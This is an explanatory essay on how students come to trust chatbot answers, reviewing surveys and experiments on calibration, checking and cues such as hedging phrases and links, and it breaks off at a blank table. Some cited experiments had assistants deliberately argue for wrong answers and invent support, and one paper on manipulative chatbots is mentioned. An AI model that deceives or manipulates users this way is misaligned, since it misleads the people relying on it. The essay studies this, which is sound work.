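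Seeing errors firsthand might discourage people from using assistants more than a lesson would. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about a quarter of whom were students. It concludes that false answers make people cautious in some contexts but do not lead to blanket mistrust. Of the 187 who used assistants, 49% said false answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one.

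The evidence that participants adjusted their caution to the context is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only 11% of them described consciously adjusting their trust to the situation. One of these participants trusted ChatGPT fully when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Others may do the same without mentioning it, since many of the questions were open-ended. But the answers also fit a simpler account, that about half of the participants weren't bothered by the errors and nearly a third lost much of their trust.

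Some people apparently lost trust during the survey, after seeing an example of a false answer. One wrote, "Let's see if I'll stop using ChatGPT altogether." The researchers didn't contact participants again, so they don't know whether this person stopped. Students might react similarly to a classroom demonstration like the garbled map in Charleston.

Qiu and colleagues interviewed 15 teenagers in Shanghai. Fourteen had received unsatisfactory answers from chatbots, including invented references, but most rarely considered giving them up. However, the researchers had recruited only students who used chatbots, and chose interviewees with extensive experience, so the sample would not have included anyone who had quit because of early errors.

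### Who stays away, and why

Few students avoid AI completely. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates used AI in some way and 94% used it for assessed work. Use is less common in American schools but has grown quickly. A Pew survey found that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). In 2024, 26% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, although that question covered no other chatbots.

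Students who avoid assistants mostly use them less or for fewer tasks. British undergraduates most often said they held back because they might be accused of cheating or get false or biased results. The risk of an accusation put off 42% of them, according to the radio station LBC. Fewer students worried about each of these risks than a year earlier. A student who fears a misconduct hearing might avoid even an assistant they trust completely, so low use is poor evidence of distrust.

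People who don't use AI also differ in their reasons. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) surveyed Italians of all ages, including 373 who didn't use chatbots. Of these, 59.5% preferred not to use them or saw no use for them, while 40.5% didn't know chatbots existed or couldn't use them. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability. A lesson on how to use an assistant would help the second group, but it might not help people who have already decided against using one.

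#### Differences by income and gender

British undergraduates from households whose main earner had a managerial or professional job were more likely to use AI to generate text (59%) than those whose main earner did manual work or was unemployed (51%). The first group was also more likely to use it for programming and data analysis. Stephenson and Armstrong don't know why, but note that cost can't be the whole explanation because ChatGPT has a free version.

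Lower use doesn't necessarily mean lower trust. In a survey of 198 computing students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan, students who were the first in their family to attend university trusted AI output more than other students (3.30 against 2.75), according to *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026). A warning might be more useful to these students than to classmates who are already wary, but the difference in trust was only just significant (p = .043).

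Saudi women in that survey trusted AI less than Saudi men did. In Qiu and colleagues' survey in Shanghai, girls also trusted chatbots less than boys did, averaging 34.5 out of 60 compared with 39.1 for boys. If schools teach everyone the same distrust, girls may fall further below the level of trust a good assistant deserves, while some boys may still be above it. But neither survey shows whether the girls and women were too wary or the boys and men too trusting, because the researchers didn't compare trust with how often the assistants were right.

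### Encouragement and guidance in Chile

If students use assistants less, it isn't obvious that they will learn less. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials in an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. One encouraged students to use an assistant and the other advised them how to use it. Gallegos had built the assistant within ChatGPT from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets and exams. Its welcome message told every student to treat its answers as indicative and to ask the teaching staff when in doubt.

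In the encouragement trial, 101 of 303 students received three messages promoting the assistant in the two days before the midterm exam. In the comparison group, 51% of students used the assistant. Among students who received the messages, use was 11 percentage points higher and awareness of the assistant was 21 points higher, but midterm grades hardly differed.

Before the final exam, Gallegos again randomly chose students, this time 140 of 289, to receive three emails with prompts to copy. The first prompt told the assistant to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer and make the student complete each step. The second asked for practice questions without solutions, followed by corrections. The third email warned against mistakes and overconfidence, and its prompt told the assistant to solve an exercise, check its own answer and say which part might be wrong.

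| | Encouragement, midterm exam | Guidance, final exam |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used the assistant | +11 points | +11 points |
| Exam grade, in standard deviations | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| 95% interval for the grade | −0.17 to 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.41 |
| Students who passed the exam | Not reported | +12.8 points |

The results for the guidance emails come from the paper's tables, and its abstract gives slightly lower figures of 0.21 standard deviations and 12 points. The gain came from questions that required written reasoning, with no clear change on multiple-choice questions. This pattern fits the emails' emphasis on working step by step.

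Gallegos concludes that students learn more from guidance on how to use an assistant than from adopting one. The guidance emails do seem to have helped, but it is less certain that they helped more than encouragement did. The intervals in the table overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Encouragement may have raised grades as much as guidance did, or lowered them slightly. It also led only about one student in nine to start using an assistant, so any benefit would be hard to detect.

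The guidance emails also raised the share of students who used the assistant from 49% to about 60%, and the average number of uses from 2.9 to 4.0. Some of the gain may therefore come from students using the assistant more, not only from using it better. However, students who received the emails were also more likely to say they used the assistant mainly as a tutor.

Students who received the third email's warning about mistakes, along with two practical suggestions, used the assistant more and rated it more useful (5.4 out of 10, compared with 3.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the three emails, so a warning on its own might have had the opposite effect. But the trial shows that a teacher can tell students to check an assistant's work without driving them away from it.

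Neither trial shows what happens to students who avoid AI. In the guidance trial, 95% of the comparison group used some other AI tool for studying, so Gallegos was comparing different ways of studying with AI.

### When using an assistant reduces learning

The clearest evidence that avoiding an assistant can help comes from the trial with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students mentioned earlier. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran it in Turkey and published it in *PNAS* in 2025. Students practised with a standard assistant based on GPT-4, with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints, or without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

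| Compared with students without AI | Practice score | Later exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version with hints | 127% higher | About the same |

False answers can hardly explain the lower exam scores, as in the 30-month Chinese study described earlier. Students with the standard assistant probably scored lower because they copied solutions and so practised less. Students with the tutor version did much better during practice, but that gain did not carry over to the exam.

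Other trials have been more positive. Gallegos cites randomised evaluations in Nigeria and India in which AI tools improved learning when students had guidance. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, the OECD also says that tools made for learning can support more durable learning through hints and guided questions.

The way a student uses an ordinary chatbot also seems to matter. *AI and College Student Learning* describes a late-2023 experiment that assigned 660 university students to make no, brief or engaged use of ChatGPT during a quiz. Among those who followed their instructions, brief use lowered quiz scores and engaged use raised them. The quiz measured how well students did with ChatGPT at hand, not what they could do later without it. More than half of the students assigned to use ChatGPT didn't, which the study attributes to greater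 trust in their fellow students. Some may instead have seen no need for help.

#### What PISA 2025 can and cannot show

The OECD's PISA survey provides much wider but only correlational evidence. Students who never or almost never used AI to draft texts for writing assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The gap remains after adjusting for socio-economic status, and the article equates it with about a year and a half of teaching.

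AI probably didn't cause all of this gap. Students who struggle at school have more reason to ask a chatbot to write for them. Drafting essays with AI also seems unlikely, by itself, to hurt a student's performance in science so much.

The pattern changes with what students use AI for. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that students who used AI weekly to help them learn did about as well in science as those who didn't use it. Frequent users whose schools had taught them to assess the quality of AI-generated information did slightly better than students who used AI rarely or never. This is encouraging for schools that want to teach judgment, but the better results may be due to differences in which schools offer these lessons or which students get them, since advantaged students report them more often.

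### Finishing the task and learning to do it

An assistant can help a student finish today's work but leave them less able to do it alone next month. Whether students lose out by avoiding assistants therefore depends on what the work is for. A student emailing a hotel in Spanish just needs a good email, but if the same email is homework, the purpose is to learn Spanish.

Whether avoiding an assistant raises a student's mark depends on how much the exam counts. In the Turkish study, students with the standard assistant scored 48% higher on practice and 17% lower on the exam than students without AI. If a course mark combines the two scores, and students without AI average the same on both, avoiding the assistant raises the mark only when the exam makes up more than 74% of it. In the Chinese study, where homework scores were 18% higher with AI and exam scores 20% lower, the threshold is 47%.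 A student who cares only about marks may therefore benefit from using an assistant in one course and avoiding it in another, even though it reduces learning in both.

Better accuracy won't remove this reason for restraint, because it makes copying more rewarding while the student still gets no practice. Warning students only about false answers could make the problem worse, since a student who has confirmed that an assistant's solutions are correct might see no further reason to work without it.

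Avoiding an assistant also means a student learns less, if they would have used it well. A student in Chile who ignored the assistant out of distrust would have missed its practice questions and corrections. A blanket rule against assistants prevents both copying and tutoring, so its effect depends on which one the student would otherwise have used the assistant for.

### Whether students stop believing the teacher

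If a teacher says chatbots are unreliable but students find them useful every evening, the students might conclude that the teacher doesn't know much about chatbots. They could then ignore the teacher's better advice too. This is plausible, but no study seems to have measured it.

A few loosely related survey results suggest that official advice has limited influence on what students do. Only 14% of the British undergraduates said that encouragement from their institution made them more likely to use AI, while 47% cited improving their work and 45% cited saving time. Students were evenly split on whether their institution encouraged AI use (37% agreed and 36% disagreed), but nearly all of them used it. In a King's College London survey, reported in Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026), most students had noticed problems in AI-generated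 work, but fewer than half said they regularly checked it. None of these results show that students think less of the people who give the advice.

The risk probably depends on how well the warning matches what students see. Suppose a warning leads a student to expect that 30% of an assistant's answers are wrong. The student then checks 20 easy answers from an assistant that is right 97% of the time. There is a 54% chance that the student will find no errors. If 30% of answers were wrong, that chance would be less than one in a thousand. A student who finds no errors would be right to doubt the warning, and might also doubt the person who gave it.

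Students' experience would be more likely to confirm a narrower warning. If a teacher says that assistants often invent references when they work from memory, and 35% of such references are invented, a student who looks up three has a 73% chance of finding at least one fake. The student would then have a reason to take the teacher's next warning seriously. A trial could test this by giving some classes a general warning and others a specific one, letting them all use an assistant for a month, and then asking how much they believe the teacher about something new.

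## What students would need to rely on assistants well

Students can learn how often an assistant is right only by comparing its answers with the correct ones, and most homework gives them no occasion to do this. Recent experiments suggest that without this comparison, people hardly adjust how much they rely on an assistant.

### Feedback on which answers were right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods of analysis fixed in advance. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, half of them on physics, and then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own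 answer. The assistants ran on GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. The researchers told them which side to argue and allowed them to make things up.

Some participants learned the right answer after each discussion and others never did. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
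|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (US adults) | Sure, correct half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded about as many people as one that had always been right. The third experiment found a 10-point gap in favour of the assistant that was always wrong, but this could be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the assistant with the better record far more often. The third experiment is the strongest evidence for this because the researchers assigned feedback at random. In a version of that experiment where the assistant only named an answer, without any conversation, 25% of participants given feedback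 followed the assistant that had been right and 6% followed the one that had been wrong.

But feedback didn't help participants recognise a false answer. In the third experiment the assistant was always wrong on the fifth question, so everyone who followed it made a mistake. Averaged across assistants with good and bad records, about 44% of participants made that mistake with feedback and about 43% without it. Feedback had taught them which assistant to trust, and a good record made the one false answer more convincing. Outside the laboratory, it would usually be sensible to accept that risk, since an assistant with a good record is mostly right.

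The experiments also cast doubt on how well general warnings work. The instructions in the second experiment told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, yet the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded 89% of them. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have done some good. In the first experiment, 61% of the participants who had seen the assistant fail four times still took its advice on the fifth question, although the group later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They had been unsure of their own answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

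Trust in the assistants started high and fell when people saw errors. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. This supports the claim that people believe chatbots too readily at first, at least when the chatbot is trying to persuade them.

Ordinary assistants don't argue for an assigned side, and their mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate ones. Participants couldn't look anything up and earned nothing for being right. The contrast between the assistants was also extreme. Four answers are enough to tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, but an assistant that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting five in a row right.

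Jones and colleagues point out that people seldom get prompt, clear feedback on advice in everyday life. Schools are an exception, because teachers have answer keys. But if the teacher marks only the student's final answer, the returned worksheet doesn't help much, because the student may have forgotten what the assistant said. A student who writes the assistant's answer in the margin can compare it with the marked answer when the worksheet comes back.

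### Knowledge of where an assistant fails

People need time to learn an AI's pattern of errors from feedback on single answers, but someone who already knows the pattern can tell them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked without AI. A second received an AI's answers and a statement that it was 90% accurate. A third also saw a note whenever an item was of a type the AI handled badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

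Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of the 10 from types it handled poorly. In the bird task, for example, it confused red-bellied with red-headed woodpeckers.

The notes helped on two of the tasks, though the evidence is modest. People with both the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points on reviews and 0 to 16 on birds (95% intervals), but they weren't reliably more accurate overall than people with only the AI. On satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate, the notes made no clear difference.

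The notes worked as intended for the woodpeckers. People could tell the two birds apart by themselves, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answer without a note, and recovered when they also read a note saying that the AI often confused the two. For reviews, the notes didn't improve accuracy on the types they described. People had little idea which short reviews were fake, so learning that the AI was probably wrong didn't help them work out the correct answer.

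Participants could have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, by following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing its answer on flagged ones, because there were only two possible answers. Copying the AI every time would have scored 73%, and the average participant scored less than that. A student can't reverse an assistant's answer in this way, because knowing that a date is probably wrong isn't enough to work out the right one.

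The notes, which named the AI's specific weaknesses, had no detectable effect on how much people trusted it or wanted to use it again. However, with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in either.

Each note in this experiment appeared beside the item it applied to, but students in a classroom have to remember the weakness and notice when a question falls under it. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions of weaknesses short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and including something the user can do. "It often invents references when it can't search the web, so open every one" meets these conditions, while "It can hallucinate" leaves out where to look and what to do.

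### Enough of the subject to see an error

Knowing the subject gives a student some protection even without feedback or a description of the assistant's flaws. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and found that people who were initially right were harder to mislead when they were more confident. Their fitted model predicts that the assistant would talk 82% of these people out of the right answer if they were 50% confident, but 60% if they were 90% confident. For people who were initially wrong, the predicted share giving up their answer fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range, so confident people gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

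Confidence is not a reliable sign of knowledge, though. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead intuition. People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but the assistant persuaded them just as often. People who reported more enjoyment of effortful thinking resisted it better, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale measuring that enjoyment.

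Partial knowledge can be enough to catch a bad mistake. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), whom Jones and colleagues cite, asked people for the years of historical events and then gave them an adviser's estimates. People learned which advisers were good without ever seeing the right dates. Someone who isn't sure when Americans signed their constitution still knows that it wasn't 1450, but they couldn't choose between 1787 and 1789. Assistants' mistakes are now more often that small.

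A capable assistant doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. The gap can arise anywhere in the exchange. For example, a person who doesn't know which symptoms matter may not tell the assistant about the important one.

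Ordinary subject teaching therefore also prepares students to use assistants. But students most want help at the start of a unit, when they must depend more on checking.

### Skill in checking

Students often struggle with basic ways of verifying an answer and have serious misconceptions about how accurate AI is, according to research that Haritz and colleagues cite. A teacher who says "check it" could mean any of several quite different tasks, each of which takes practice.

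The simplest check is to ask for sources and open them. Jonathan Broersma, a fifth-grade teacher in Wyoming, has his pupils question an assistant's responses and wants them to have its sources so they can see where the information came from, according to Education Week's *Schools Play Game of Media Literacy Catch-Up as AI Use Rises* (2026). The pupil then has to find the sentence in the source that supports the claim, because it is easy to mistake a page on the right topic for support even when it never mentions the claim.

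Lateral reading helps when the source is unfamiliar. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described the method after watching professional fact-checkers, who soon left an unknown website to see what others wrote about it. Many students and historians stayed on the site and judged it by its appearance. An assistant's answer often has no author or publisher to investigate, so the student has to look up the claim itself, ideally in a source that didn't get it from the same place as the assistant.

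In mathematics and science a student can often rework the answer. This may take much less time than solving the problem, as when a student substitutes a proposed solution back into an equation. One of the questions that Jones and colleagues used was whether a billiard ball has a rougher surface than the Earth would have at the same size. Even when it argued for the correct answer, the AI in the fourth experiment repeatedly got the size of Mount Everest wrong, in one case making it 0.15 mm tall on a 57 mm ball. Everest is about 8.8 km high and the Earth about 12,700 km across, so the height is

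57 mm × 8.8 / 12,700 ≈ 0.04 mm

Nobody had told the model to make this mistake. It was in an otherwise sound argument for a true conclusion, so a reader who agreed with the conclusion would have had little reason to look for it.

Questioning the assistant itself is a less certain check. Among students who had attended the French workshop, follow-up questions were associated with better answers, but those students were asking for fuller explanations, not trying to find falsehoods. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some people received no feedback. Among those who disagreed with the assistant in the first four rounds, conversation persuaded 81% when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. When the assistant only named an answer, it persuaded 25% when right and 32% when wrong. Conversation seems to have helped people tell true answers from false ones, but also to have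 led more of them to accept a false answer. The comparison is exploratory, and the assistants that told the truth also had a truthful record.

### A check that fits the stakes

The formula for when checking is worthwhile justifies a longer check when a mistake would be serious. Students need judgement to apply it, because how serious a mistake is depends on what they will do with the answer. An error in the boiling point of ethanol may lose a student a mark in a quiz, but in a laboratory it could lead someone to heat a flammable liquid too far.

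Adults with good reason to check a chatbot's output also fail to. In July 2026, a State Department presentation at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro included a map of Africa that mislabeled every country. Nigeria, which has a coast, appeared landlocked in the Sahara. *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that the image carried a watermark of OpenAI's tools and that a staff member had made it while hastily changing the slides. Comparing it with an atlas would have taken a minute. Lawyers can look up the cases they cite, but Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filings that cite invented ones.

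The officials and the lawyers already knew that accuracy matters. Haste better explains the map, so students may need a habit they can keep under a deadline, such as first checking the claim that the others depend on. If an essay argues that a law reduced child labour by half, the student should check that figure before the spelling of the minister's name.

### Why lessons about flaws go out of date

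The garbled map from the Charleston training shows how quickly a demonstration can become outdated. In late November 2025, Brilliant Maps' *23 Examples Of AI Being Dumb When It Comes To Making Maps* (2025) still said that AI couldn't make good or accurate maps from scratch. That same month, Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could put clean text into pictures, which had been a problem for years (Fortune, 2025).

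By August 2026, the accuracy of a chatbot's map depended on the tool. *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use to Make Such a Ridiculous Map* (Novak, 2026) describes a small test prompted by a Kentucky middle school that had sent pupils home with a planner in which their state was labelled "Venecky". ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all drew accurate maps of the United States. Google's Gemini produced gibberish, including a state called "Nontana" next to Montana. A world map has more labels and may be harder to draw, and the results could already have changed.

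A teacher who repeats the demonstration might therefore get a correct map. A class that had been told "this is why you can't trust it" could reasonably conclude that the problem has been fixed and the assistant can now be trusted. But neither the correct map nor the garbled one is good evidence about the accuracy of the assistant's history answers.

Updates can also make an assistant worse at a task. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the research group Bellingcat found GPT-5 considerably worse than an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, at working out where a photograph was taken. The older model identified the street in a picture of a city, while GPT-5 chose the wrong country. Students who had learned to trust the older model from its successes would have trusted GPT-5 too much.

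Like the map, a list of flaws goes out of date when the model changes. Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with every update, which is possible for a company that tests its own model but hard for a school that trained its teachers last summer. Teaching students how to test an assistant makes more sense than teaching them how reliable it is. They can use the test on future models and in their own subjects, which published benchmarks may not cover.

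Verdicts are still somewhat useful because they are quick to teach and help students decide what to test first, such as references. Some will also stay true as models change, such as the verdict that fluent prose is no proof of accuracy. Young children can't run a test that uses percentages, so they will need simple advice from an adult who has kept up with how assistants are changing.

### A lesson in testing an assistant

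A school might teach such a test in a history class that has just finished a unit on the First World War. The teacher would hand out 20 questions with known answers, 15 on causes and dates and 5 that ask for a book and page supporting a claim. Before seeing the assistant's answers, each student would write down the chance that it will get each question right. The class would then put the questions to the assistant, check all 20 answers and score the predictions.

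The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, suits this purpose. It is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the predicted chance that answer i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Predicting 50% for every answer gives a score of 0.25.

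Suppose a student puts the chance that an assistant will answer each of four questions correctly at 90%, 90%, 60% and 20%, and the assistant gets only the first and third right. The squared gaps between prediction and outcome are 0.01, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.255. The confident mistake on the second question accounts for most of the total and makes the student's score slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time.

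Students also can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. Lower scores are better, and a student who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they write 70% and 0.30 if they write 100%.

Suppose the assistant gets 14 of the 15 ordinary questions right but only 2 of the 5 references, for a total of 16 out of 20. The table compares four students.

| Student | Predictions | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
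|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts everything | 30% on all 20 | 0.410 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Trusts everything | 100% on all 20 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Knows the average | 80% on all 20 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows where it fails | 95% on 15, 40% on the references | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.053 |

The last two columns come from a formula that another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, published in 1973:

B = calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r)

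Calibration error is the average squared gap between the chance a student states and the share of answers that turn out right when the student states it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share, r. The last term depends only on the assistant, and here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Blanket distrust scores worst in this example, and neither it nor blanket trust has any resolution. Only the student who separates references from the other questions scores better than a student who always states the overall share.

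The class then repeats the exercise in another subject or with a newer model. A student who reuses the old predictions will see from the score whether they still fit. Raw scores from different rounds aren't comparable, because they depend partly on how often the assistant is right. If it gets 19 of 20 answers right, anyone who writes 95% for every answer scores 0.0475. Each student should compare their score with r(1 − r) for that round, where r is the share of answers the assistant got right.

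Twenty questions are too few to measure a good assistant's error rate. An assistant that gets a tenth of questions wrong still has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. If 25 students each test 20 different questions and pool the results, 15 errors in 500 would put the error rate at roughly 2% to 5%. The teacher may also need to include some hard questions so that the assistant makes some mistakes. The class should know this, or it will mistake the error rate on hard questions for the overall rate.

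Students might learn to predict an assistant's success on the lesson's worksheets but not think to do so while writing an essay. The lesson also has them predict from the question alone, whereas at home they have a persuasive answer in front of them. Asking students to predict again after reading each answer would show whether reading it improves their judgement or only raises their confidence.

A trial could randomly assign classes to this lesson, to a general warning of equal length, or to the same 20 questions and answer key without any predictions. The third group would show whether predicting adds anything to feedback. A month later, students would work on a new subject with a model they hadn't tested. The researchers would record how many right and wrong answers each student accepted, which answers they checked, whether the checks succeeded and how long they took. If the lesson works,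 d′ should rise and students should concentrate their checks on the answers most likely to be wrong. Accepting fewer wrong answers would not be enough to show that the lesson works, since the warning alone might have that effect.

### Time and trained teachers

Schools may not have the time or staff for this. Teachers often lack the time or funds to attend training, according to University of Minnesota Libraries' *New workshop improves AI literacy for K-12 educators* (2026). It describes a full-day workshop in June 2026 that Lindsay Matts-Benson designed so that teachers could be paid to attend. Education Week reports that some researchers also argue that teachers will struggle to teach AI literacy if they haven't learned it themselves.

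Training on a large scale is possible but expensive. An eight-person team gave more than 150 AI literacy sessions across Utah with a $500,000 grant from a healthcare provider, which is as much as $3,300 a session. Gecker and Bynum report concerns that children in poorer districts will get less of this attention. A lesson that needed an AI specialist in every school would widen that gap.

The prediction lesson depends mostly on what teachers already know. A history teacher has the questions and answers and can explain why a wrong answer is wrong. Checking 20 answers about the First World War is also revision for the history test, so the class would spend much of that time revising anyway. A spreadsheet can calculate the scores. The teacher would not need retraining whenever a company releases a model, because the class would run the same exercise on it.

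This reply is weaker in primary schools, where pupils haven't learned percentages and might only sort questions into "will get it right" and "won't". It also depends on the school having devices and allowing assistants. If the school doesn't, the teacher could run the 20 questions at home and bring printed answers. Students could still make predictions and get feedback, but they wouldn't practice questioning the assistant themselves.

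## Changing the assistant instead of the student

Companies could also change what users see, for example by marking an assistant's doubtful answers. Researchers have tested such marks and other changes, mostly with adults.

### Wording that expresses doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people in the United States answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on only four of the eight. In two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a phrase expressing doubt. Everyone could search the web.

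| Group | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI, "It's unclear, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

The figures are estimates from statistical models, so the last column isn't a simple average of the other two. The phrase "I'm not sure, but" reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy by about 9 points. People accepted 52% of the wrong answers instead of 67%, without accepting fewer of the right ones, which implies that d′ rose from about 0.76 to 1.24. The impersonal wording had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

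The phrases appeared at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. People who saw "I'm not sure" on some answers also did better when the assistant gave a wrong answer without the phrase (44% correct, against 33% in the group that saw no expressions of doubt). The phrase therefore seems to have worked partly as a general warning, for people who could check the answers. They reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it.

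People with no AI still did best, because this AI was wrong half the time. At the rates in the table, people using an AI that expressed no doubt would do better than people working alone once the AI was right on about 75% of questions. If half its answers included "I'm not sure," it would need to be right on only about 58%.

### How accurate the signal has to be

Expressions of doubt would help more if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Of the 150 doubtful answers, 40% are wrong, compared with 4.7% of the rest. A student who checks only the doubtful answers, and checks them perfectly, will find 60 errors. If the assistant instead expressed doubt about 150 answers at random, the student would find about 15 errors.

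Under the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, if the stakes are low and the check is perfect, checking a doubtful answer is worth up to 0.80 of the value of a right answer, while checking any other answer is worth only 0.09. An accurate signal could therefore replace "always verify" with a rule that students have time to follow.

But a student may take the absence of doubt as a guarantee, and in this example 40 wrong answers have no mark. Kim and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which language models' expressions of doubt and certainty matched their accuracy poorly. A company could instead measure its model's confidence by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, but this would miss errors the model repeats every time.

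Qazi and colleagues, who ran the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, designed a later trial around signals of this kind. It involved 72 AI-trained physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 and combined a figure for the model's baseline accuracy with a confidence signal for each case. Physicians can use the accuracy figure only to set a general level of caution, so they need the signals to see which cases to check more carefully. Such a design would succeed if physicians made fewer mistakes when the advice was bad, without rejecting more of the correct advice.

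### Explanations and sources

Assistants usually add a paragraph of supporting detail to their answers, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested these two additions separately with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

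| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Three links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is unsurprising with such misleading questions. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as a good lesson should.

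Explanations can still help if the AI is right often enough. At these rates, adding an explanation to a bare answer would improve people's accuracy if the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. For an answer that already had links, the AI would have to be right more than about 57% of the time. A good assistant's explanations will mostly persuade people of things that are true.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they opened a link and 24% when they didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer seem more credible. The links were real and mostly accurate, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an assistant gives a false answer with invented references.

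Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help a student who doesn't know the subject, since spotting a contradiction takes only careful reading.

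*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A worked solution to an equation can meet that condition because a student can follow each line or substitute the result back in, but a fluent paragraph about the causes of a war usually can't meet it.

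### Arguments for and against an answer

An assistant could also present the case against its own answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high school graduates. Five groups of 25 judged AI answers to eight problems from India's engineering entrance exam, half of which the AI had got wrong. The participants knew some science but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

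| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
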